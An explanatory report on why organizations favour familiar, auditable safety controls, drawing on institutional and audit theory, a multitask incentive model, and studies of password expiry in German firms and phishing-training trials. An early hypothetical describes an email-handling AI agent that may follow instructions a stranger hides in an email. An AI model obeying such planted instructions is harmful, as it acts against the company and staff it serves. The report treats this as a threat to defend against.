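# Why organizations adopt the safety controls they already know rather than the ones needed

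## What safety controls are and why familiar ones tend to come first

A safety control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. It can be a rule such as a speed limit, a technical barrier such as a relief valve on a boiler, a test such as a crash test, or a power to stop something, such as the red button beside an escalator. When a new hazard appears, managers have to decide which existing controls to extend to it and which new ones to build. Sociologists, accounting scholars and economists have each given reasons to expect managers to favour the existing ones, sometimes with less protection as a result.

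Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its staff's email, answer routine messages and book travel. Within a day, the company can require a second login step for everyone who uses the agent, add a page about it to the yearly security training, and log who uses it and when, because it already does all this for other software. But unlike that software, the agent may also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. To prevent this, the company would have to decide which actions the agent may take in response to outside messages, build a control that blocks every other action until a person approves it, and test that control by attacking it. Nobody on the staff has done this before, and it might not work.

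The login step, the training page and the log are familiar controls because the organization or its profession already used them for an earlier hazard. The barrier is a needed control, meaning one that someone has shown to reduce the harm in question or, if the harm has not yet occurred, one that blocks a stated way it could occur. A control can be both familiar and needed. The login step keeps a thief with a stolen password away from the agent, and it would be enough if that were the only danger. A needed control may still be insufficient, since a barrier can close one path to a harm and leave several others open.

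The clause about harms that have not yet occurred matters most for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Some of the disasters these frameworks address have never happened, so nobody can learn from past accidents which controls work. Evidence about how organizations choose their controls must therefore come largely from older hazards.

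### How an audit works

Auditability is how easily an outsider can check from records that a control exists and that someone carried it out. It might influence which controls a company chooses.

An audit starts from criteria, which are written statements of what should be the case. For example, a criterion might be that the company closes people's computer accounts within one working day of their leaving. The auditor then gathers evidence, in this case the personnel department's record of each departure and the computer system's record of each closure. If 400 people left during the year, the auditor will probably compare the dates for a sample of them, perhaps 25. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion, a written judgement on whether the company met the criteria. In this report, "certificate" means any such written finding by an outside body, whatever the profession calls the document.

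A company can receive a clean opinion and still be unsafe, for two reasons. First, auditors may check only a sample. If the company in this invented case had missed the deadline for 20 of its 400 leavers, a random sample of 25 would still contain none of the failures a little more than a quarter of the time. A larger sample reduces that risk. Second, the criteria may leave out a threat, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. The opinion here covered only leavers, so it would still have been correct if an intruder had got in through a current employee's account. Good auditors interview people, watch procedures and ask whether a control's design could achieve its purpose, but they still do so against criteria written beforehand.

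Some controls are much easier to document and check than others. Closing an account leaves two dates that anyone can compare. The barrier around the email agent leaves a record that it exists and a count of the actions it held back, but only a skilled test can show whether it would stop an ingenious attacker, and the result may change when the company updates the agent. An engineer's habit of refusing to approve designs she doesn't understand may leave no record.

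### Familiarity, existing tools and auditability

An organization might favour the controls it knows for at least three reasons, and each gives grounds to expect different organizations to adopt different controls.

Familiarity is the simplest explanation. A security manager applies old controls to a new hazard because she learned them in training and her counterparts at other firms use them. If this explanation is right, organizations will copy one another's controls even where nobody checks.

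The standard account of such copying is *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983 and later reprinted (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000). DiMaggio and Powell argued that once organizations form a recognizable field, managers who try to change their organizations make them more and more alike. They named three processes. Coercive pressure comes from regulators and from others on whom the organization depends. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to imitate each other when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes through the professions, whose members carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. Here, "familiarity" means imitation and professional training, while coercion relates more to the audit.

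The theory has limits, and Powell (2023), one of its originators, discussed some of them in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture that reused the article's title. His 75-word summary of the argument begins with competition. Where competition is fierce and weeds out poor performers, organizations in the same niche will come to resemble each other anyway, because what works survives. The 1983 argument is for fields where that selection is weak and where, among other possibilities, success is "ambiguous or unpredictable". Protection against rare disasters fits this description fairly well, since a year without a catastrophe looks much the same whether the controls were good or the company was lucky. Still, the article grew out of research on publishers, public television, nonprofit arts organizations and community groups, so its extension to refineries or AI companies is a hypothesis. Powell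 also listed criticisms a reviewer would make of the article today, including that it explains how practices take hold but not how they disappear. That is a serious omission for safety controls, because an old control that nobody removes keeps using staff time.

Existing tools are a separate factor from familiarity. They are the software, staff and procedures that an organization has already bought or built for another purpose, and they make some new controls easier to add. A firm whose login software includes a setting for a second login step can adopt that step in an hour, while a firm with older software must first buy something. If existing tools shape adoption, two firms with the same hazard and equally well-read managers should choose different controls when they own different tools. A control that nobody in the firm had heard of last year could also spread quickly if it arrived as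 a setting in software everyone there already used, which familiarity alone would not predict.

If organizations choose controls because they are easy to audit, they should favor controls that leave records. This preference should be strong where a certificate wins customers or an inspector can impose a fine, and weaker where no outsider checks.

The best-known treatment of this idea is *The Audit Society*, by the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999). It traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that organizations had increasingly formalized their own performance so that auditors could check it. On this view, auditing changes organizations, often in unintended ways. Shore and Wright (2026), in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, describe how auditing spread from company accounts to schools, charities and professional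 bodies, which all had to produce records and minutes to make themselves auditable. In British universities, the two academics say, work on what auditors measured, such as efficiency savings, took their time away from the teaching, research and pastoral care they thought important. Their account describes the mechanism clearly, but they disliked the change and do not measure how much teaching suffered.

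*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) looks back at Power's book and discusses three of the objections critics have raised: that its argument centred on the United Kingdom, that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and that it described a logic of auditability without saying what mechanism kept it going. Sampling on the dependent variable means collecting only cases where the effect occurred. Twenty examples of organizations that audits distorted don't show how common such distortion is, and stories of misplaced safety controls don't show how common misplaced controls are.

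Power has since proposed the missing mechanism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. He accepts that broad theories of legitimacy explain why organizations adopt practices of doubtful value, but finds them weaker at explaining how adoption happens and why auditing keeps growing despite criticism from academics and practitioners. He argues that the explanation lies in the audit trail, because creating one produces accounts that an auditor can use and also shapes the dispositions of the people who create it. If he is right, some of the appeal of auditability would remain after the auditor leaves and become hard to distinguish from familiarity.

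### When formal structures part from practice

The theories of legitimacy that Power had in mind go back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), an article on why organizations have so much formal structure that seems to have little to do with their work. Meyer and Rowan argued that modern societies supply ready-made parts for organizations, such as personnel departments, research units and safety programmes, along with a general belief that a proper organization has them. Adopting these parts gives an organization legitimacy, which brings money and protection from blame, while leaving them out makes it look negligent, whatever its results. But general rules often fit particular work badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. So the organization keeps the structure, lets the work differ from it and avoids looking closely at the difference. Meyer and Rowan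 called this separation of formal structure from practice decoupling.

One of their examples is safety. A company needs formal safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", because without them it could be charged with negligence and, at the extreme, the state could close its buildings. Another example is hospitals, which they argue make sure that a patient gets accepted treatment from a qualified doctor but try to ignore information on cure rates.

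The article also ranks organizations by how easily outsiders can judge what they produce, with decoupling more likely where this is harder. Customers and governments can inspect every car that leaves a factory, so a carmaker has to keep its structure fairly close to its work. They can't inspect high-school graduates the same way, and schools depend more on credentials. A control against a rare disaster is closer to the school's end of the range, because its intended result is that nothing happens, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

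Meyer and Rowan expected organizations of this kind to minimize inspection, while Power described an age in which inspection was everywhere. The two accounts are compatible if most of the inspection is of records. An auditor can confirm that the safety committee met twelve times and leave the committee as disconnected from the plant as before. But the accounts disagree about what happens to the work. Under decoupling, it carries on much as before behind a respectable front, whereas in Power's account the audit changes it. A researcher who visits a company soon after it earns a certificate could in principle see which of these has happened.

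Meyer and Rowan (1977) took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society well or badly, and they thought that the good faith built up by ceremony might get the best efforts out of people in awkward circumstances. They offered illustrations and proposals for research rather than measurements. A recent paper that extends their idea to companies that use AI calls for more caution, because it contains no data and its propositions are untested. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) distinguishes the visible apparatus of AI governance (committees, ethics policies, job titles) from an organization's actual ability to change or restrict an AI system. An advisory committee without a veto, for example, is part of the apparatus but has no power to restrict the system. This distinction applies decoupling to AI. Frimpong also proposes that more regulation can reduce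 real control, as authority scatters among compliance, legal and ethics staff and outside vendors.

### How rewards for one task drain another

A firm can also carry out its visible controls in earnest and end up less safe, because they take people away from more useful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain the economics of this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write, which the tests didn't measure, and concluded that a flat salary would be better.

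In the model an employer pays an agent whose effort the employer cannot observe. The agent divides effort among several tasks. Some tasks produce a signal, such as a test score, that reflects effort plus luck, and others produce no signal. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. With a single task, the only drawback of a high rate is that it exposes a cautious agent to luck, for which the employer must compensate. With two tasks that compete for the agent's time, a higher rate on one draws effort from the other. For a measured task 1 and an unmeasured task 2, the best rate is proportional to

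B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The fraction, which depends on how the agent's costs rise with effort, is the amount of effort that leaves task 2 when one more unit goes into task 1. So the employer should reward measured work for its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is valuable enough, the best rate is zero or even negative, and this can be true even when the measurement is perfect.

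Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze the case of a homeowner who hires a builder to renovate a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and helpful, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. They prove that the best contract is a fixed fee, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. The proof also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, since otherwise the builder would do nothing for a fixed fee.

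The cited evidence is about pay and doesn't cover safety controls. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's results was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents on commission. The same reasoning applies to safety controls only if they also compete for the same limited effort.

In an invented example, a firm has 10 units of effort to spend on safety. It bears half of any loss, and outsiders bear the other half. Each unit spent on a visible control, one that an auditor can check, cuts the total loss by 1. Each unit spent on a hidden control, which leaves no usable record, cuts it by 3. Because the firm bears only half the loss, it gains 0.5 from a visible unit and 1.5 from a hidden one. Suppose an audit then brings the firm a reward for each visible unit, either customers who insist on a certificate or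 a lower insurance premium.

| Audit reward per visible unit | Firm's gain from a visible unit | Firm's gain from a hidden unit | Where all 10 units go | Total loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Hidden control | 30 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Hidden control | 30 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Visible control | 10 |

The firm switches when the reward passes 1, because 0.5 plus anything above 1 exceeds 1.5. It then moves all its effort to the audited controls, and the loss prevented falls from 30 to 10. The managers need not be cynical or lazy for this to happen. They work as hard as before, carry out every control the auditor examines, and gain 17 at a reward of 1.2, compared with 15 without the audit. The people who bear the other half of the loss are worse off.

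The reward needed to make a firm switch from hidden to visible work depends on how much of the loss the firm bears. A hidden unit prevents 2 more in losses than a visible one, so the firm switches when the reward reaches twice its share of the loss: 2 if it bears everything, 1 if it bears half and 0.2 if it bears a tenth. A modest commercial advantage from a certificate could therefore redirect the work if a disaster would mostly harm people outside the firm. Later writers on AI regulation have modelled something close to this as proxy compliance, which means meeting the visible requirement while doing less to reduce the harm than would be best for society.

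The example is deliberately simple. In a real firm, the tenth unit of effort spent on a control usually achieves less than the first, so effort would usually shift gradually. The reward might also persuade the firm to put more effort into safety overall, although the firm would have to add 20 units of visible effort just to get back to 30. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several solutions. The employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, find a way to measure the other one, or give the two tasks to different people so that a bonus for one cannot draw effort away from the other.

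### The case for starting with what is known

This view may be too suspicious. A manager facing a new hazard with a small budget may be doing the job well by starting with logins, logs and lists of agents. Familiar controls are often cheap, and people know from experience what they do. Many are also needed for later controls. For example, a company cannot spot unusual behaviour by its email agent without a log of usual behaviour, and it cannot shut off an agent it does not know it has.

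If we change the invented example so that the first 4 visible units cover the basics, they might each cut the loss by 4, while later visible units still cut it by 1. With no audit reward, the firm begins with those 4 units, because each brings it a gain of 2, against 1.5 for a hidden unit. It then puts its remaining 6 units into the hidden control, and the total loss prevented is 16 plus 18, or 34. With an audit reward above 1, the firm starts with the same 4 units but puts the other 6 into visible work too, and the total loss prevented falls to 16 plus 6, or 22. An observer who saw only the first 4 units could not tell whether the firm had an audit reward.

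An organization's decision to start with familiar controls is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation, and what it does afterwards is better evidence. A manager who chose a control because it was cheap and proven should drop it when the proof fails, and should fund a needed control once someone has shown that it works and is affordable. If the reason was habit, the organization would keep the old control even where no outsider asks about it. If the reason was existing tools, it would keep the control where the software still turns it on by default, and if the reason was auditability, it would keep the control where the auditor's checklist still includes it. The explanations are easiest to tell apart when experts stop recommending a control and a company can remove it by changing a setting.

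## Password expiry in German companies after the advice changed

Password expiry requires people to choose a new password after a fixed time, often 90 days. Security agencies recommended it for years and then advised against it, and an administrator can usually turn it off in a settings menu. That makes it a good case for distinguishing between familiarity, existing tools and auditability as reasons for keeping a control.

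### Why experts recommended expiry and then changed their minds

*Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) describes two arguments for expiry that were once good. Criminals often obtain a stolen list of passwords long after the theft, and by then employees with expiring passwords would have changed them. Guessing a password by trying one combination after another also takes time. A limit of 90 days seemed short enough that a password would change before it was guessed, and long enough for employees to tolerate.

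Research weakened both arguments. When forced to change a password, many employees edit the old one slightly, turning Hamburg7 into Hamburg8, so a thief who has the old password can guess the new one. In 2010, Yinqian Zhang and two colleagues built a program that applied common edits to people's old passwords. According to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2025), the program guessed 41% of the new passwords in an offline attack, where the attacker tests guesses against a stolen file, and 17% in an online attack through a login page. Thieves also act quickly. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a study by the security company Agari in which attackers used half of the stolen logins within twelve hours, too soon for even a monthly change to prevent many attacks.

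Expiry still has some value. Some attacks try only the exact passwords found in leaks, so even a small edit can defeat them. The ISB, the Swiss federal government's IT steering unit, thought forced changes could make sense for especially critical systems but not for others. The case against expiry is that it adds little security and takes up employees' time, and that it is better to watch for signs of a stolen password and force a change then.

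The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended regular password changes in its 2004 guideline. It dropped the advice in a 2016 draft, and in the 2017 edition it said that organizations "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes, a term NIST uses to discourage a practice. The latest edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), forbids the practice to anyone who wants to conform to the guideline: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." Verifiers check passwords, and CSPs, or credential service providers, manage login credentials. Verifiers must, however, force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

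Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) followed at the beginning of 2020. The 2019 edition of its handbook, the IT-Grundschutz Compendium, stated that passwords "SHOULD be changed at appropriate intervals", but the 2020 edition stated that changes based only on the passage of time "SHOULD be avoided". The BSI told companies to detect compromised passwords instead, for example by looking for simultaneous logins from different places, and to consider regular changes only if they could not do this. To follow the new advice in full, a company that had no way to detect stolen passwords had to build or buy one as well as change a setting.

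No law obliges companies to follow the compendium, but following it is one way to get a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. The certificate lasts three years and requires yearly audits, so Gerlitz and colleagues reasoned that the new advice should reach industry within three years.

### How many companies dropped it

Three of the researchers had surveyed German companies in September and October 2019, shortly before the BSI changed its advice. The team ran the survey again in late 2020, early 2022 and January 2023, each time using the BSI's newsletter to invite people responsible for their company's logins. Respondents described their password policy in their own words or pasted it in. For the comparison, the researchers kept only the 2019 respondents who had also come through the newsletter.

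| Survey | Companies | Policies that mentioned expiry | Share | Companies that required two-factor login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 54 | 39 | 72% | 22% |
| 2020 | 52 | 27 | 52% | 33% |
| 2022 | 63 | 22 | 35% | 56% |
| 2023 | 80 | 28 | 35% | 51% |

In 2023 the researchers also asked directly whether the company forced password changes after a fixed interval, and 45% of respondents said it did. Only 35% had mentioned expiry when describing their policy, presumably because some had left it out. The paper's conclusion compares the 45% with the 72% from 2019, but the 2019 figure comes from the question about describing the policy, on which the share fell from 72% to 35%. The 45% is the better estimate of how many of these companies still had expiry in 2023.

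The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Gerlitz and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the true share had stayed the same. They ran it twice, both times leaving out the few respondents who gave no policy. The first test included only companies that said explicitly whether they had expiry, with 39 that did and 1 that did not in 2019, and 28 that did and 18 that did not in 2023. The second also counted companies that did not mention expiry as having none, which raised the number without it to 13 in 2019 and 44 in 2023. Both probabilities rounded to 0.00.

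On the second count, the odds that a company had password expiry were 4.7 times as high in 2019 as in 2023. The first count gives a ratio of 25, but that ratio depends on a single company without expiry in 2019. The second count is easier to believe, because 73% of the 2023 respondents who had not mentioned expiry turned out not to have it.

It is less clear whether the companies that kept expiry relaxed it. The share of all companies that required a password change every 90 days fell from 33% to 6%, and one respondent wrote, "We went from 90 days to 1 year." But the researchers found no significant lengthening when they compared the intervals at 38 companies with expiry in 2019 and 27 in 2023 (Wilcoxon rank-sum test, p = 0.131).

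These results count against a strong version of the claim that organizations keep using the controls they already know. About two years after the BSI changed its advice, the share of policies that mentioned expiry had halved, and the share of companies that required two-factor login had more than doubled. The survey can't establish how much of this change the BSI caused. It has only one measurement from before 2020, so the decline in expiry may have begun earlier, and it has no comparison group of companies whose national agency still recommended expiry. Different companies also answered each time. Companies with at least 1,000 employees made up 46% of the sample in 2019 and 29% in 2023, but this probably doesn't explain the decline, since they were still 44% of the sample in 2022, when the share of policies that mentioned expiry had already dropped to 35%.

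Companies were nevertheless slow to drop a practice that the national agency, the BSI, no longer recommended. In May 2021 the German software firm d.vinci announced that it would stop making users change their passwords every 90 days. It had followed the BSI's old recommendation and took 15 months to follow the new one. Many other companies took longer, even though all the survey respondents were recruited through the agency's newsletter. In late 2020, a quarter of the respondents did not know that the advice had changed. Companies that never read the newsletter may well be slower still, although Gerlitz and colleagues point out that people with a strong interest in security might also keep any measure that seems to improve it. The share of companies still requiring regular password changes did not fall between 2022 and 2023, but with samples this small, a further drop of ten percentage points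 could have gone unnoticed.

### Why the others kept it

In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their company still made passwords expire, and some gave more than one reason. The table pairs each reason with the explanation it fits best. Gerlitz and colleagues did not make these pairings.

| Reason | Answers | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It increases security | 17 | Familiarity or good sense |
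| It is best practice | 2 | Familiarity |
| It is left over from the past | 5 | Familiarity |
| The company's own management or rules demand it | 4 | Familiarity, among managers |
| Official or industry rules demand it | 5 | Auditability |
| Customers demand it | 3 | Auditability |
| The company has no alternative in place | 4 | Existing tools |
| The company is in the middle of removing it | 1 | Auditability |

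The 17 answers about security are hard to classify. About half were vague, such as the remark that expiry "gives some security", and these look like habit. The other eight were more specific. One respondent feared that employees would reuse their password on another service that criminals had broken into, and thought this risk became too great after a year. Expiry offers some protection against this. Familiarity accounts for 11 of the 41 answers if none of these 17 reflect it, and for 28 if all of them do.

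Belief in expiry can't be the whole explanation. Only 23% of respondents said regular changes were best practice, about half the share whose companies required them. So at least roughly half of the companies with expiry had a respondent who did not call it best practice. One respondent's chief executive had insisted on it against the security department's advice. In such a company, the policy follows the idea familiar to the chief executive, and educating the security staff won't change it.

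Only four respondents said they kept expiry because they had no alternative, but answers to a separate question suggest that the problem was more widespread. Of 66 respondents who described how they detected compromised passwords, 36 had technical checks and 25 had none. Those without checks said they lacked the technology, lacked staff and money, faced organizational obstacles, or did not know how to do it. The BSI's instructions on detection were vague. They suggested evaluating log files and mentioned that special security products were available.

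Companies without such checks may have been following the BSI's advice when they kept expiry, since the agency allowed it as a fallback. Among companies whose respondents gave clear answers about both practices, 20 of the 25 without checks had expiry, compared with 13 of the 25 with checks. This is the direction one would expect if existing tools influenced the choice, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The 13 companies that had both are clearer examples of keeping a control after the advice supporting it had changed, because they already had the substitute.

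Fewer answers mention demands from outside the company. The respondent whose company was removing expiry wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced." Others cited customers' contracts, rules for handling classified documents, or the payment-card industry's security standard. An employee who no longer believes in expiry may be unable to remove it while someone outside the company still asks for it.

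Audits could also have sped up the change, since an auditor working from the BSI's 2020 text should have asked why a company still required passwords to expire. Gerlitz and colleagues found that 27.5% of the companies in 2023 held a certificate relevant to IT security, but they did not test whether certified companies were more or less likely than the others to have kept expiry. That comparison would have tested the role of auditability more directly than respondents' own explanations.

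### Administrators and universities in North America

For *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators*, Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues interviewed 11 US administrators between November 2021 and April 2022. Seven still made passwords expire. Six mentioned security as a reason, and six said that expiry was standard practice. Six had chosen 90 days, a figure they took from existing standards such as NIST's old guideline. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common expiry is, but they do show how an old rule can stay in use.

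Changing the setting was easy. One administrator described logging into a console, altering the password policy and pressing save. But someone else usually made the decision, and seven of the 11 said that management would officially start any update. One administrator wanted to abolish expiry and knew that the company's policy had fallen behind NIST's advice, but expected to need a formal exception for some departures from management's requests.

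Another administrator's system stopped people from reusing their last four passwords. Auditors reported that the requirement was five, and the director had the staff fix it. Sahin and colleagues also found that administrators often accepted the password rules that came with their software, and two said they would have added further checks if the software had offered them by default. Outside checks and existing tools both affected password policies at these organizations, although the administrators who kept expiry mostly defended it on grounds of security and custom.

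Apthorpe and colleagues read the online policies of 135 colleges and universities in the United States and Canada, a larger sample but one that shows less about the institutions' reasons. They updated their findings to May 2025, about eight years after NIST's 2017 edition. Of these institutions, 27% still required everyone to change passwords regularly, 10% required it of some people, and another 13% recommended it. Written policies may differ from practice, so the team emailed the IT departments of 100 institutions to check. They received only four useful replies, all of which supported the data.

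Apthorpe and colleagues argue that incentives can't fully explain this. Dropping expiry saves time for users and for the staff who help them when they forget a new password, so a university that knew the current advice would seem to have every reason to follow it. They suspect that expert knowledge reaches practitioners slowly, an explanation close to familiarity. Similarly, Hickford (2024) told NIST in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* that many security professionals Hickford had worked with still thought NIST recommended expiry. Hickford's report is one person's experience, and Apthorpe and colleagues did not interview the people who set university policy.

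At least one institution introduced regular password changes knowing that they were no longer considered best practice. It explained on its website that the changes limited how long attackers could use a compromised account, and that it had chosen an interval somewhere between 90 days and never.

The universities had been quicker to adopt some other new controls. Seventy percent required everyone to use multi-factor login, in which a password alone is not enough. Most of those that required or recommended it used an outside service such as Duo or Microsoft Authenticator. Buying a new control may be easier than dropping an old one. That would fit the criticism Powell relayed, that theories of imitation explain how practices take hold better than how they disappear.

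### What the payment-card standard now requires

Some companies had a contractual reason to keep expiry. Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard for companies that handle card data, required new passwords every 90 days. In version 4, the rule covers only systems where a password is the sole login factor, according to an answer on the website of the PCI Security Standards Council, which runs the standard. For those systems, companies can either change passwords at least every 90 days or continuously analyze the security of accounts and adjust access in real time.

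Version 4.0 of the council's standard also requires multi-factor login for all access to the part of a network that holds card data, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A company that uses multi-factor login on every system the standard covers can drop expiry, and its assessor marks the rule "not applicable" and documents why. One that still relies on passwords alone for some of those systems can satisfy both the card standard and NIST's ban on periodic changes only by analyzing accounts continuously. That requires a tool the company may not own, while its software already includes a 90-day timer, which records a date for each password that an assessor can check.

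## Phishing training and what a randomized trial found

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords, opening harmful files or sending money. Organizations that train employees to recognize them are following current advice, because official bodies still require or recommend this training, though they have dropped password expiry. The main evidence that the training does little comes from experiments in which randomly chosen employees went without it.

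### Who asks for the training and what record it leaves

Training usually takes one of two forms. An annual awareness course requires every employee to complete online videos and quizzes. In embedded training, the organization sends its staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email, and only those who click the link see a page that explains the mistake and teaches them what to look for.

In the 2023 edition of its guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advises medium and large healthcare organizations to send simulated phishing emails to their entire workforce at least once a month. HHS calls the method "incredibly effective" without citing a study. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also requires "a security awareness and training program for all members of its workforce" (quoted in HHS's *July 2017 OCR Cyber Newsletter*). Outside healthcare,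 the payment-card standard and ISO 27001 call for awareness training too, according to *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025). Organizations also train their staff because of insurers' guidelines.

Both forms of training leave records that an auditor can check. A personnel system can log the date each employee finished the annual course. The software that sends simulated phishing emails logs who clicked, how long they stayed on the lesson page and whether they pressed the button at the end. HHS suggests tracking the percentages of employees who click and who report the email. HIPAA's separate rule on privacy training, reproduced in TeachPrivacy's *HIPAA Text*, requires organizations to document that they provided it.

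### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of both forms in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They analyzed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing that UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, sent to 19,789 employees between January and October 2023. The emails used ten lures, or pretexts for clicking, such as a shared document or a parking violation. Each employee received one email a month, and the order of the lures varied between employees.

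The medical center randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page that did not mention phishing. Of the other four groups, two got a page of advice to read and two got an interactive exercise with questions. Within each pair, one group got general advice and the other got advice about the email they had just clicked on.

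Every employee had to take the annual course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. They instead compared people who had taken it recently with people who had taken it long ago. Earlier studies had found that knowledge from such courses fades within months, so people who had taken it recently should have clicked less often, but they did not. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), a slight decrease that was not statistically significant. People who were overdue for the course clicked about as often as people who had finished it within the past month. This comparison was not randomized and could not detect a benefit that never faded, but it provides no evidence that retaking the course each year helps.

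Embedded training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% in the four training groups compared with the control group, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. In absolute terms, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. If an organization sent one email to 1,000 people, about 17 fewer would click because of the training, but about 120 still would, and one click is often enough for an attacker.

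Embedded training is limited because it teaches only the employees who click on a simulated phishing email. In a typical round, only about a tenth clicked, so the rest received no lesson that month. Many of them needed one, since 56% of employees had clicked at least once by the end of the eight months. Hundreds avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

### Why the control group matters

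The choice of lure affected clicking far more than the training did. The table shows the results for five of the ten lures.

| Lure | Click rate in the control group | Range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
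| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

If a company sent the vacation email in January, bought a training program and sent the password email in June, its click rate would fall from about 31% to about 2%. The training would seem highly effective even if nobody had learned anything. If the emails were sent in the opposite order, the training would seem to have made employees much more likely to click. A control group that receives the same emails at the same time removes this problem, because the choice of email affects both groups equally.

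Few organizations have such a group, and a manager with a target to meet could take advantage of that. Rozema and Davis rated the difficulty of their phishing emails on a scale developed by NIST and found click rates of 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. They point out that an organization aiming for a click rate of around 2% may reach it by sending emails that are much easier to spot than a sophisticated attacker's.

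### Completion rates as a measure of safety

Most employees at UC San Diego Health barely looked at the embedded lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only about 24% of them. Depending on the type of lesson, 37% to 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts on web pages may account for some of these. Employees completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom from repetition doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate.

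The best evidence for requiring employees to finish their training comes from the interactive lessons. Among employees who had received one, the odds of clicking on a later email were 19% lower for those who had completed a lesson than for those who had not. But employees could close the page at any time, and completion was not randomly assigned, so those who finished may be more careful people who would have clicked less anyway.

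Ho and colleagues offer a reason to think that the interactive lesson itself helped. If completion merely identified careful people, those who completed the reading-only lessons should also have clicked less, and they did not. This argument is suggestive but incomplete, because finishing an interactive exercise takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page and so may select more strongly for careful people. The general version of the exercise had the lowest completion rate of the four types, at 15.6%. Ho and colleagues leave open whether employees who currently close the page would also benefit.

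With all four types of lesson combined, employees who had completed at least one lesson did not click on phishing links significantly less than colleagues in the training groups who had completed none (odds ratio 0.963, 95% confidence interval 0.903 to 1.027). Each additional reading-only lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. This doesn't prove the lessons did harm, because employees could complete several only if they had clicked several times, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for that.

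A completion rate shows whether an organization delivered its training. It measures safety only if completing the training makes people less likely to be fooled, which was doubtful at UC San Diego Health in three of the four analyses: those of the annual course, the reading-only lessons and all embedded lessons together. On average, 83.7% of employees were up to date with the annual course when a simulated email arrived, but an auditor who confirmed that figure would have learned almost nothing about who would click. Making the embedded lessons compulsory would raise completion, which is the measured task in the multitask model, but employees might click through without paying attention, which is the unmeasured task.

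### Other trials and the evidence in favor of training

An earlier randomized experiment found that embedded training made employees more likely to fall for simulated phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a company with businesses including logistics and finance. Over 15 months, the company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails. Half were assigned to see a lesson page if they fell for one, and the other half saw no lesson. Employees assigned to the lesson clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the others. They also more often did what an attacker would want, such as entering a password or enabling code in an attachment.

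Lain and colleagues suspected that the page had reassured people. Among survey respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. The survey had only 151 complete responses, so this explanation is tentative. Employees could ignore the lesson, as they could in San Diego, so the experiment did not test compulsory training.

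Rozema and Davis did test compulsory training, at a US financial technology company. Some employees watched videos and took a quiz, others also did interactive exercises, and a control group received no training until the study was over. Each employee was then sent one simulated phishing email. Of the 12,511 who finished the study, 10.5% of the trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.450). But the control group had only 462 people, which leaves a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. The study is therefore consistent with no effect and also with a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Training may also have reduced clicks on hard emails and increased them on easy ones (p = 0.014). Rozema and Davis did not count this as significant, though it would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

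The control group was small because the company needed most employees to take their annual training on time for compliance. A similar policy had left San Diego with no untrained group to compare against for its annual course. Requiring everyone to take training produces complete records but makes it harder to find out whether the training works.

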